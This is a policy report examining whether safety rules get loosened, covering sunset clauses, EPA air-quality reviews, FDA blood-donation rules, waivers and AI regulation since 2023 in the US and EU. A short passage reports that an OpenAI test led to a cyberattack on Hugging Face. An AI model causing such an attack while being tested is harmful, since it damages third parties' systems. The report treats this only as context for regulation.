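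The security rules for chemical plants ended with much less thought. In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security require high-risk plants to guard against terrorists stealing or releasing dangerous chemicals. Congress set the programme to expire after three years, then kept renewing it. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 for another extension. Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate, wanting a review of whether the programme duplicated others, and senators left for their summer break without passing the extension.

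About 3,200 plants then no longer had to comply, and the department lost its power to inspect them. Some protection probably remained. Fagan (2013) argues in *After the sunset* that temporary laws go on affecting behaviour after they expire, and a company that has already built a fence has little reason to take it down. But the department could no longer check whether protections were still in place, and it has since repealed the standards.

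| Rule or power | Expired | Who wanted it to end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida trucking controls | 1980 | The House, after a review | The controls stayed off |
| Assault weapons ban | 2004 | House leaders | Congress has not restored it |
| Idaho's rulebook | 2019 | Nobody; the chambers disagreed over procedure | Agencies reissued about four-fifths of the chapters |
| Texas plumbing rules | Governor suspended the 2019 expiry | Nobody; the chambers passed different bills | The legislature renewed the board in 2021 |
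| Section 215 of the Patriot Act | 2020 | Critics in both parties | A narrower power replaced it |
| Chemical-plant security | 2023 | Nearly nobody; one senator blocked a quick vote | The department repealed the standards |

Accidental lapses are consistent with the claim that governments never choose to loosen safety rules, but they can have the same effect on safety as deliberate loosening. Whether lawmakers repair a lapse seems to depend on who notices it. Plumbers and builders in Texas needed a working licence system straight away, whereas when the chemical rules lapsed, the plants had fewer obligations and people living nearby saw no difference.

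This suggests that sunset clauses have a weakness as a way to remove bad rules. An end date means that a rule's supporters must get it renewed, and Olson's theory predicts that small groups with a lot at stake will do this best. Licensed professions and nuclear companies can organise to save laws that benefit them, while the scattered people whom a safety rule protects may not know that it is about to expire. The end dates Romano proposed for banking laws carry the same risk. Florida's truckers were well organised and still lost, but a committee had spent months examining the law and asking its supporters to justify it.

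## Do rules designed to be revised get looser as well as tighter?

A sunset clause does not require anyone to study a rule before it ends, although Florida's legislators did. Under adaptive regulation, governments are supposed to revise a rule based on what they have learned about it. If that works, rules should loosen when a danger turns out to be smaller than feared and tighten when it is greater.

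### From fisheries to pollution

The idea of designing rules to be revised comes partly from people who manage fisheries, forests and rivers. Gregory, in *Learning and Adaptive Management*, explains that these managers often know little about what their actions will do. In adaptive management, they therefore treat policies as planned experiments and compare the results. For instance, a fisheries agency might set different catch limits in similar bays and count the fish in each.

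In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons* (2003), Thomas Dietz, Elinor Ostrom and Paul Stern applied similar thinking to shared resources such as fishing grounds. They argued that fixed rules tend to fail because they rely too heavily on what their writers knew at the time. Users need reliable information about the resource, ways to settle conflicts and enforce rules, and institutions that can change. Carl Folke and colleagues developed this idea of adaptive governance in 2005, with more attention to how agencies, researchers and local users learn from each other.

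Fishery managers can raise the catch limit when stocks recover, so loosening is a normal part of managing a fishery. Fishers also have some reason to be careful, since they will catch less later if the limit is too high. A factory owner who wins a looser pollution limit mostly puts other people at risk, so it is harder for everyone to agree on what the evidence means.

### Different ways to plan a revision

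Harvard Kennedy School's *Adaptive Regulation* (2019) summarises work by Duke University regulation scholars Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, who distinguish discretionary from automatic revision. In a discretionary revision, officials look at the evidence and decide what to do. In an automatic one, lawmakers choose in advance a formula that changes the requirement when some measurement changes. Governments have used self-adjusting rules for more than a century, according to *Beyond Algorithms* (2021).

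A mostly automatic formula loosens and tightens the drug testing rule for American truck drivers. Trucking companies must carry out enough random tests each year to cover a set share of their drivers. If fewer than 1 percent of tests are positive two years in a row, the regulator may lower that share from 50 to 25 percent, which it did in 2016. The positive rate reached 1 percent in 2018, so the share went back up to 50 percent in 2020. Loosening is harder than tightening, because it takes two years below 1 percent and an official's decision, while a single year at 1 percent or above makes tightening compulsory.

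Governments can also review a rule once or repeatedly on a schedule. *Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (Bennear and Wiener, 2021) argues that repeated reviews are most useful where science or technology changes quickly, because the results of a single review soon go out of date. But each review takes staff away from other work. According to The Regulatory Review's *Pursuing Periodic Review of Agency Regulation* (2021), Bennear and Wiener found at least 40 American statutes that call for periodic reviews, which agencies carry out inconsistently. Agencies are more likely to do a review if the law gives a number of years than if it just says "periodically".

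*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives a theoretical argument for revising rules in both directions. It models a regulator that is unsure what developers know about a new technology. The best policy in the model combines a fixed tax with a cap, which the regulator tightens or loosens as it learns more. The result describes what a regulator should do, so it doesn't predict how real regulators behave.

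### How rare planned adaptation is

In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) searched for American programmes that practised planned adaptation, which requires committing in advance to review a rule and organising a search for new evidence.

They began with 32 initiatives from a 1996 report by two government lawyers, conversations with officials and lawyers, and the reform plans of successive presidents. Nineteen were environmental, health or safety programmes at particular agencies, four were agency programmes in other fields such as defence and banking, and nine covered the whole government.

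McCray and colleagues excluded more than half because they could not confirm that anyone had carried them out, or because they changed only minor procedures. Six of those excluded were promises to review rules every two, three or five years.

Planned adaptation requires both learning and change, but other agencies did only one of the two. Oye (2016), in *Lessons of the Past*, counts three initiatives that changed without learning and seven that learned without changing. The Department of Transportation, for example, shelved 70 regulations with no sign that it had studied their effects. NHTSA published a series of studies of how well its road safety rules had worked, but its staff did not know of any rule that the agency had adjusted as a result.

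Five programmes met both conditions. They covered air-quality limits, aircraft safety, the monitoring of medicines already on sale, and recommended nutrient levels for people and for animals. Oye later counted only four, leaving out aircraft and medicines but including a review of radiation standards. The number depends on how strictly one applies the definition. We can't estimate from the survey what share of all rules are adaptive, because McCray and colleagues asked around for likely examples rather than drawing rules at random.

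Outsiders usually imposed planned adaptation on the agencies. Congress added five-year reviews of air-quality limits to the Clean Air Act in 1977, as a last-minute detail while reconciling two versions of a bill. In 1975 it separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from the Department of Transportation. Cargo doors had failed on some DC-10 airliners, and critics accused the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House of resisting the board's advice. Pressure for better monitoring of medicines grew after the painkiller Vioxx turned out to have serious side effects.

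### Why agencies, firms and campaigners resist

Agencies have practical reasons to leave old rules alone. A company may put off complying with a rule that the agency might soon soften, and officials who change their minds can look weak or unprincipled. Reviews also use money that agencies would rather spend on new rules. Oye adds that regulators worry about weakening the case for their existing policies and encouraging calls for deregulation.

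Some agencies avoid even gathering the evidence. Oye describes how American officials declined to run further tests that their own scientists had recommended on a suspected case of mad cow disease, partly because they thought more testing would undermine confidence in the existing procedure. Some of those tests were later run and came back positive.

Firms may not welcome a review, even of a rule they think is too strict. The firms in a market are the ones that have survived under its existing rules, and they need predictable rules to plan investments. According to Oye, they also fear that any change will make the rule stricter. If firms believe the ratchet claim, they may help to make it true, because they won't ask for a review even when the evidence favours a looser rule.

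Campaigners might also want to reopen rules they consider too weak. McCray and colleagues speculate that campaigners hold back because companies can better afford to contest the same rule every few years.

Without reviews, rules can outlast the uncertainty that led to them. In IRGC's *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), the engineer Granger Morgan gives the example of cast metal parts, in which regulators required extra metal when casting was poorly understood. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still there.

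Neglect can also preserve rules that are too lax. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted trans fats as safe in the 1970s. A large study of nurses linked them to heart disease in 1993, but the agency did not move to ban them until 2013. Oye estimates that the delay caused 7,000 to 30,000 extra deaths a year.

### Fifty years of air-quality limits

The air-quality programme offers the best evidence of whether planned revisions loosen or tighten rules, because the EPA has reviewed the same few pollutants for decades. In each review, EPA staff summarise the research and a committee of outside scientists checks their work. Policy officials then decide whether to recommend a new limit, and the head of the agency makes the final decision. Reviews have often run late, and some began only after a lawsuit.

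McCray and colleagues say the reviews tightened some standards and relaxed others, but do not say which. The table gives the main changes to the limits that protect health, in parts per million (ppm) or micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³).

| Pollutant | First limit | Main changes since |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 9 ppm over 8 hours and 35 ppm over one hour (1971) | None |
| Lead | 1.5 µg/m³ (1978) | Cut to 0.15 in 2008 |
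| Nitrogen dioxide | 0.053 ppm over a year (1971) | One-hour limit added in 2010 |
| Sulphur dioxide | 0.14 ppm over a day and 0.03 over a year (1971) | Stricter one-hour limit of 0.075 replaced both in 2010 |
| Ozone | 0.08 ppm over one hour (1971) | Raised to 0.12 in 1979; replaced by an 8-hour limit of 0.08 in 1997, cut to 0.075 in 2008 and 0.070 in 2015 |
| Particles | 75 µg/m³ over a year, for all sizes (1971) | Limited to smaller particles in 1987; separate limit of 15 for fine particles in 1997, cut to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024 |
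| Hydrocarbons | 0.24 ppm in the early morning (1971) | Abolished in 1983 |

The clearest loosening came in 1979, when the EPA raised the ozone limit by half. The original limit had relied heavily on a study of asthma patients near Los Angeles that the agency later considered weak evidence. The EPA first proposed 0.10 ppm, but White House economists pressed for a weaker limit because of the cost of meeting it, and the agency settled on 0.12. Oil companies and environmentalists both sued, and a court upheld the new limit in 1981. The EPA made the change before it was required to review the limit, which it first had to do by the end of 1980.

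Later reviews cut the ozone limit three times, but today's limit is not clearly stricter than the one from 1971. The 1971 limit applied to single hours and allowed only one hour a year above it. Today's limit applies to eight-hour averages, which can't exceed the peak hour within them, and it disregards the three worst days of each year. A city that just meets today's limit could therefore have broken the 1971 limit, although long periods of moderate ozone could put a city over today's limit without breaking the 1971 one.

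The EPA abolished the hydrocarbon limit, which had been only a guide to controlling ozone, because hydrocarbons did no direct harm at the levels found in city air. In 2006 it also dropped the annual limit for particles up to 10 micrometres across, but kept the daily limit, after finding too little evidence that long-term exposure to the coarser particles was harmful.

Even so, most revisions tightened the rules. Since 1980 the EPA has abolished or replaced some health limits, but it has never raised the numerical value of one. This supports the claim that rules tend to tighten, though fear of blame is not necessarily the cause. The EPA is not allowed to consider cost when setting these limits, so it cannot loosen one just because it proved unexpectedly expensive. It has to rely on health evidence, and for several pollutants researchers found harm at lower levels than they had expected.

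Researchers discovered the harm from particles partly because the government funded the work. Congress added money for particle research, and the EPA funded a ten-year programme to inform the coming reviews. One study followed more than 8,000 people in six cities and found that those in the more polluted cities were more likely to die, after allowing for differences such as smoking and weight. As evidence grew that the smallest particles did the most damage, the EPA shifted its limits from visible smoke to fine particles. By the estimates that McCray and colleagues cite, particle control accounts for about 90 percent of the benefits of Clean Air Act rules, which make up three-quarters of the benefits of all federal regulation. These estimates imply that controlling this one pollutant produces about two-thirds of the benefits of all federal regulation.

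Some reviews leave a limit unchanged. The EPA reviewed its health limits for carbon monoxide in 1985, 1994 and 2011 and kept them each time.

### The dispute over fine particles

In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual fine-particle limit to 9 µg/m³ but kept the 24-hour limit at 35. The agency expected the change to prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths by 2032, according to *PM2.5 Standards Mark Biden Air Quality Win* (Jones, 2026). Its scientific advisers all thought the old annual limit of 12 was inadequate. Most favoured a limit between 8 and 10, and a minority preferred 10 to 11, according to *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026).

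Under President Trump, the EPA asked a federal appeals court to strike down the soot rule it had issued under President Biden. The court refused on 26 June 2026. King (2026), in *DC Circuit rebuffs Trump bid to revoke Biden soot rule*, reports that the court also rejected the argument of industry groups and Republican-led states that the agency had no power to issue the rule.

Meanwhile, the EPA had not named the areas that exceed the new limit, and states' deadlines for planning how to clean up their air don't start running until it does. In July another court ordered it to name them by 6 February 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The delay was a form of policy drift. The EPA could still raise the limit through an ordinary review, but it would have to justify the change with evidence.

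### Blood donation and mad cow disease

Blood donation rules are a clearer example of repeated loosening. In 1985 the FDA told blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man even once since 1977. By then, HIV had infected about half of all Americans with haemophilia through clotting products made from donated plasma. The first HIV test, released that year, detected antibodies that can take weeks to appear, so it missed some newly infected donors.

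By the early 2000s, blood banks could detect HIV itself about ten days after infection, but the FDA kept the ban. In 2014, a man who had sex with another man once in 1978 still could not give blood. A federal advisory committee called the policy suboptimal in 2010 but voted 9 to 6 to keep it until researchers knew more about the alternatives.

In December 2015 the FDA replaced the ban with a rule that let men give blood 12 months after they last had sex with another man. It relied partly on evidence from Australia, which had made the same change around 2000 and found no increase in infected donations. The United States set up a system to monitor infections among donors, covering more than half of the blood supply, and found no rise in new HIV infections after the change.

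The FDA cut the wait to three months in April 2020. Britain and Canada had already done so, and researchers had more data from the United States, but the FDA acted when it did because the pandemic had closed blood drives across the country and hospitals were running short of blood. It made the change at once, without first asking for public comments. Higgs described crises that lead governments to add controls, but this one led a government to relax a control sooner than it otherwise would have.

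In May 2023 the FDA stopped setting separate blood donation rules for gay and bisexual men. Blood banks now ask every donor the same questions, and turn away anyone who has had anal sex in the past three months with a new partner or while having more than one partner. Britain had adopted a similar policy in 2021 and Canada in 2022, and an American study of gay and bisexual men in eight cities was testing whether such questions could identify those at higher risk. The new rule let many gay men in monogamous relationships give blood, but it excluded some heterosexual donors whom the old one accepted.

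These changes count strongly against the strict version of the ratchet claim. Unlike motorcyclists without helmets, patients who need blood have not chosen the risk, and officials could expect severe blame if patients became infected. The officials loosened the rule anyway, in steps small enough to check. The FDA made the changes through guidance, which it can revise without Congress. Still, the first step took 30 years, three times Barnett's threshold for an indefinite pause, and the better test had existed for more than half that time.

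The European Union loosened its rules on mad cow disease faster. Eating infected beef could cause a fatal brain disease, which killed more than 170 people in Britain. In 2001 the EU began compulsory testing of slaughtered cattle over 30 months old. In 2005 the European Commission published a plan for relaxing its controls as cases fell. It raised the testing age to 48 months in many countries in 2009 and to 72 months in 2011, and in 2013 it let most countries stop testing healthy cattle. The evidence for these changes came from the tests, which showed cases falling from more than 2,000 in 2001 to about 20 in 2012.

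Regulators can also plan for loosening from the start. IRGC describes how the European Medicines Agency has experimented with approving a medicine in stages, first for the patients who need it most and then for others as evidence comes in.

### Waivers and exemptions

Regulators can also release particular firms or activities from a rule without revising it. Cary Coglianese, Gabriel Scheffler and Daniel Walters call such decisions "unrules" in a 2021 article of that name. Unrules include exemptions that an agency writes into a rule and waivers that it grants later. The three searched federal law with software and found roughly one word that lifts an obligation for every five or six that impose one. Counts of restrictive words, like Romano's, therefore leave out a good deal of loosening. But the ratio doesn't show how much each exemption matters, since an exemption may excuse anything from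 a single laboratory to a whole industry.

Waivers, like bans, can last longer than officials intend. In March 2020 the federal government suspended the limits on driving hours for truckers carrying medical supplies, food and other urgent goods. The suspension was due to last about a month, but the government kept extending it, with changes, until October 2022.

Some waivers weaken protection for a whole industry. In April 2025 President Trump gave dozens of coal-fired power plants two extra years to meet stricter limits on mercury and other toxic metals. He used a clause of the Clean Air Act that allows this if the necessary technology is unavailable and an exemption serves national security.

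Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters accept that exemptions can make regulation cheaper and fairer, but warn that they also give businesses a way to exert undue influence. Courts examine exemptions less closely than new rules, partly because the people who lose protection may find it hard to sue. Exemptions may also help keep strict rules in place, since a firm with an exemption has less reason to campaign for repeal.

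### Does revision help lobbyists?

Every planned review gives lobbyists another chance to change a rule, as Texas found with its sunset reviews. Morgan writes in the IRGC report that interest groups form around a policy once it is in place and can reopen political agreements when the government tries to revise it. Schrepel (2026) warns in *Adaptive Regulation* that if governments can change rules at will, people cannot be certain what the law requires and officials can enforce it arbitrarily.

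American fuel-economy and emission standards have been both loosened and tightened, but the changes followed elections more closely than evidence. In 2012 the government set targets up to 2025 and promised a review partway through. Oil prices then fell, which weakened part of the case for the targets. A week before President Obama left office in January 2017, the EPA concluded that its standards should stay. In April 2018, under President Trump, it concluded that they were too strict. In 2020 the government cut the required improvement from about 5 percent a year to 1.5 percent, and President Biden's administration later tightened the standards again.

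The usual answer is to separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide what to do about it. McCray and colleagues found this separation in all five programmes they studied. The National Transportation Safety Board, for example, lets FAA staff take part in some crash investigations but keeps them out of its deliberations on the probable cause. The board cannot change rules, but the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

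This protection is weaker if decision-makers can replace the assessors. In 2018 the EPA disbanded a panel of specialists that was helping its scientific committee review the fine-particle limit. The committee then could not agree on whether the limit needed tightening, and in 2020 the agency kept it at 12. The Biden administration dismissed the whole committee in 2021 and appointed a new one, whose members all found that limit inadequate. The Trump administration dismissed the committee again in January 2025. An administration that replaces its advisers still cannot erase earlier published assessments, and courts can ask an agency why it now interprets the same studies differently.

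## Have AI rules been loosened since 2023?

Governments have loosened several AI rules within about two years of adopting them, though mostly before anyone had to comply with them. By comparison, the FDA took 30 years to relax its ban on blood donations from gay and bisexual men.

At the start of 2023, the United States and the European Union had hardly any binding rules written specifically for AI. Governments could therefore only loosen what they had added since, and a count that starts in 2023 will show a net increase unless they removed all of those additions. The count is less informative than which duties they loosened and whether anyone was already complying with them.

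### What governments loosened

| Date | Measure | Who it covered | What changed | Had the duty started? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Biden's AI order, revoked | Developers of the largest models | They no longer had to report training and safety tests to the federal government | Yes, about a year earlier |
| May 2025 | Chip-export rule, dropped | Exporters of AI chips and of the most powerful models | Worldwide limits never applied | No |
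| August 2025 | Colorado's AI Act, delayed | Developers and users of AI for decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters | Start moved from February to June 2026 | No |
| May 2026 | Colorado's AI Act, replaced | Same | Narrower duties, starting in January 2027 | No |
| July 2026 | EU duties for high-risk AI, delayed | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Start moved to December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
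| July 2026 | EU duty on AI literacy, softened | All companies that supply AI or use it in their work | They must support staff learning, not ensure a sufficient level of knowledge | Yes, in February 2025 |

Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make companies report on their largest models. Anyone training a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how the model was protected against theft and the results of safety tests. The department began collecting this information in early 2024 and later proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule.

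The end of this reporting duty is the best counterexample from AI to the strict version of the ratchet claim. The duty was meant to limit a technological risk, it had taken effect, and one signature ended it. American law imposed no similar duty on developers again until a California law took effect in January 2026. But the order only required companies to share information, not to change a model or delay its release, so its removal is weak evidence about stricter controls.

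The chip-export rule, which the Commerce Department published in the last week of Biden's presidency, was more ambitious. It would have capped the AI computing power that companies could ship to most countries, exempted 18 close allies, and required licences to send the most powerful unpublished models abroad. On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the department announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The rule was partly about safety, but its main purpose was to keep advanced AI away from rival countries.

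### Europe's delays and new bans

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are stand-alone systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or credit scoring, and others are built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The duties of those who make high-risk systems include managing risks, keeping technical records and making human supervision possible.

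The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties. It delayed those for stand-alone systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). National governments approved it in the Council on 29 June. It was signed on 8 July, the date on the official text, and came into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by Parliament's researchers, gives 29 May as the adoption date, but the official text and Parliament's resolution, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), contradict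 it.

The EU justified the delay by saying that companies did not yet have the tools to comply. The Act relies on technical standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. In May 2023, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to produce these standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. According to Parliament's timeline, the first of these standards appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still unfinished. Many countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the rules.

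Postponing the start also lets systems first sold during the delay stay exempt after it ends. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company first sells a hiring tool in early 2027. Under the old date, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the tool after December 2027 without complying, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

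The regulation also narrowed the Act. An AI component now counts as a "safety component" only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people or property, which excludes components that merely add convenience or improve performance. The regulation also moved machinery out of the Act's direct control, although the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

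In the same regulation, the EU banned two uses of AI. From 2 December 2026, nobody may use an AI system to create realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. Companies may not sell systems intended for these purposes, or systems that foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The Act had required the EU to keep its list of bans under review, so in this case a planned review tightened the rules.

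The regulation also put the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, in charge of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines and, with some exceptions, of systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group. The office can inspect premises and impose fines.

### Did the EU retreat?

People who see these changes as refinement can point to the missing standards, the new bans and the fact that the high-risk duties remain in the law. Parliament says the regulation keeps the Act's main provisions. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide that shares the regulation's nickname, says the regulation delayed one part of the Act, expanded another and rolled back nothing already in force.

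The last point is not quite right. The duty to ensure that staff understood AI well enough had applied since February 2025, though authorities were not due to start enforcing it until 2 August 2026. The regulation weakened the duty six days before that date. According to the official text, the stricter wording burdened small companies in particular.

The changes are arguably a retreat because the EU gave companies more time, covered fewer systems and permanently exempted more existing ones. More than 100 civil society groups had opposed the wider package of digital reforms in November 2025 as a rollback of people's rights. Critics who consider the AI Act too strict were also dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only gained time.

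Raposo's view is reasonable for the high-risk duties, since most of them will eventually apply much as legislators wrote them in 2024. The regulation is still a rollback under the definition used here, which includes delays and narrower scope. At the end of 2027, we should learn how serious it was. If the standards are ready and the duties begin, the delay will look like a correction to an unrealistic timetable. The changes will be much harder to describe as refinement if the EU postpones the duties again even though companies have the standards.

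### Colorado's first AI law never took effect

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, health care and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators then spent two years and three sessions trying to amend it (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). They postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026.

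Opponents challenged Colorado's AI law in court before it took effect, and a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the state's attorney general said he would not enforce the law that summer, while the legislature's replacement for it was pending.

Legislators introduced that replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Its duties start on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

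| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Before using a system | Run a risk-management programme, assess the system's impact and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Tell people about the system; developers supply documents on its limits and training data |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explain it, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal | Explain it within 30 days, let the person correct wrong data and offer human review |
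| Start | February 2026, later June 2026 | January 2027 |

Supporters of the new law can argue that it focuses on the duties that help people directly. It also sets out how courts should divide the blame for discrimination between an AI system's developer and the business using it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that it cancels contract terms that would make someone else pay for a company's own discriminatory use of AI. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been a little ahead of his time (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

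EPIC describes the change as a repeal of significant portions of the law and another delay. The comparison mostly supports this view. A rejected job applicant will be able to ask a person to reconsider, much as under the 2024 law, but the employer will no longer have to search for bias before using the system. The new law also requires the attorney general, until 2030, to give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before suing.

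### Why these cases are weak evidence about entrenched rules

Four of the six changes in the table of loosened rules concerned duties that had not yet taken effect. The fifth concerned the EU's AI literacy duty, which authorities had not begun to enforce. Only the reporting duty under Biden's order had been in use, and it lasted about a year.

Rules are easiest to remove at this stage because companies have not yet paid the full cost of complying, so they have no investment to protect, unlike the textile manufacturers who defended the cotton dust limits. Regulators have not yet built careers on the rules, and nobody can point to a person the rules have protected. None of these cases shows what would happen to an AI regime after ten years in force.

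Colorado and the EU show that legislators can change their minds before a law takes effect. Colorado's first law gave companies about 21 months to prepare, and the EU's gave makers of stand-alone high-risk systems two years. Companies also used the time to argue for changes. A long delay before a law applies is therefore a little like a sunset clause, because it gives opponents another chance to contest the law, but the law still takes effect if nobody acts.

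Three of the six changes (the two in Colorado and the EU's high-risk delay) also affected laws that deal at least partly with problems such as unfair hiring or lending. Critics of an AI pause worry more about controls on developing advanced AI, which governments have mostly tightened since mid-2025.

### New duties for frontier developers

The main additions to the rules since 2025 apply mostly to the handful of companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

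| Date | Measure | Who it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | EU rules on general-purpose models take effect | Developers of these models | Documentation, and risk assessments for the most powerful models |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 |
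| Spring 2026 | Illinois frontier bill | Frontier developers | Safety requirements for frontier models |
| July 2026 | New EU bans | Makers and users of AI systems | No sexual images of real people without consent and no child sexual abuse material |
| About September 2026 | California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A state agency and AI auditors | Independent assessments of frontier models, and a register of auditors |
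| December 2026 | White House deadline | Frontier developers | External safety auditors by the end of the month |

The EU delayed its duties for high-risk AI systems, but its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of those models a year later.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans to prevent catastrophes, such as someone using a model to make weapons. They must also report safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Safety Disclosure Legislation Sent to California Governor* (2025). The law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed a similar law after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's, and Illinois legislators passed a bill on frontier AI shortly before June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy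 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

California has since gone further. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models by January 2028. AB 1405 requires a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and is meant to stop unregistered auditors from selling audits.

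None of these California laws bans companies from building or releasing a model. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and neither of the two laws he signed in 2026 requires such a "kill switch". State rules for frontier models have become stricter over two years, but they mostly require companies to disclose risks and have others check their work.

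The federal government has also tried to weaken state rules. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California has passed two more laws since then.

### The White House after April 2026

Trump had revoked the reporting duties Biden imposed and dropped the chip-export rule, but his administration began adding controls in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better than earlier models at hacking. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the White House issued an order on AI security a few weeks later.

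In July, an OpenAI test led to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In August, the White House described a voluntary security framework to a few technology companies. According to LaCasse, the framework includes a process for reviewing frontier models before their wider release, but the government did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to get them.

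The administration's position then changed quickly. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described Trump as opposed to regulation. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by early December a White House group called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. They write that a bill requiring government approval before each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

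Less than two years after Trump revoked a duty to report safety tests, he was overseeing something close to a licensing system. The change followed a jump in hacking ability and a serious incident, which fits the theory that crises lead to more controls. But Congress has not put the approach into law, so a later president could abandon it as Trump abandoned Biden's.

### Promises by AI companies

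Companies have also loosened their own safety policies. These policies are not part of a safety regime as defined here, because a company can usually rewrite its policy without anyone else's agreement.

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training or hold back a model if the model's abilities outpaced the company's safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. OpenAI had made a smaller change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

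Both changes fit Bostrom's prediction that a developer that slows down on its own will stop waiting when a competitor catches up. They are the opposite of a ratchet, but they are weak evidence about laws, which can bind competitors too. California's SB 53 is a law that covers developers' own safety plans. It requires a large developer to publish any important change to its plan within 30 days and explain it, but does not prevent the developer from choosing a weaker plan.

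### What Congress has proposed

For a while, the leading proposals in Congress would have loosened state rules. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tried to agree on a milder version, but the deal fell apart and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

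In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have overridden some state laws for only three years. It would have replaced the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, but left states free to regulate how people use and deploy AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

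Unlike most sunset clauses, the time limit would have allowed more regulation if Congress did nothing. States could have applied their own rules again after three years unless Congress renewed the override.

The two sponsors and several colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that grow with the size of the developer, including risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the July bill would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks it covers. States could still regulate matters such as privacy and child safety, which persuaded the advocacy group Public Knowledge to support the bill.

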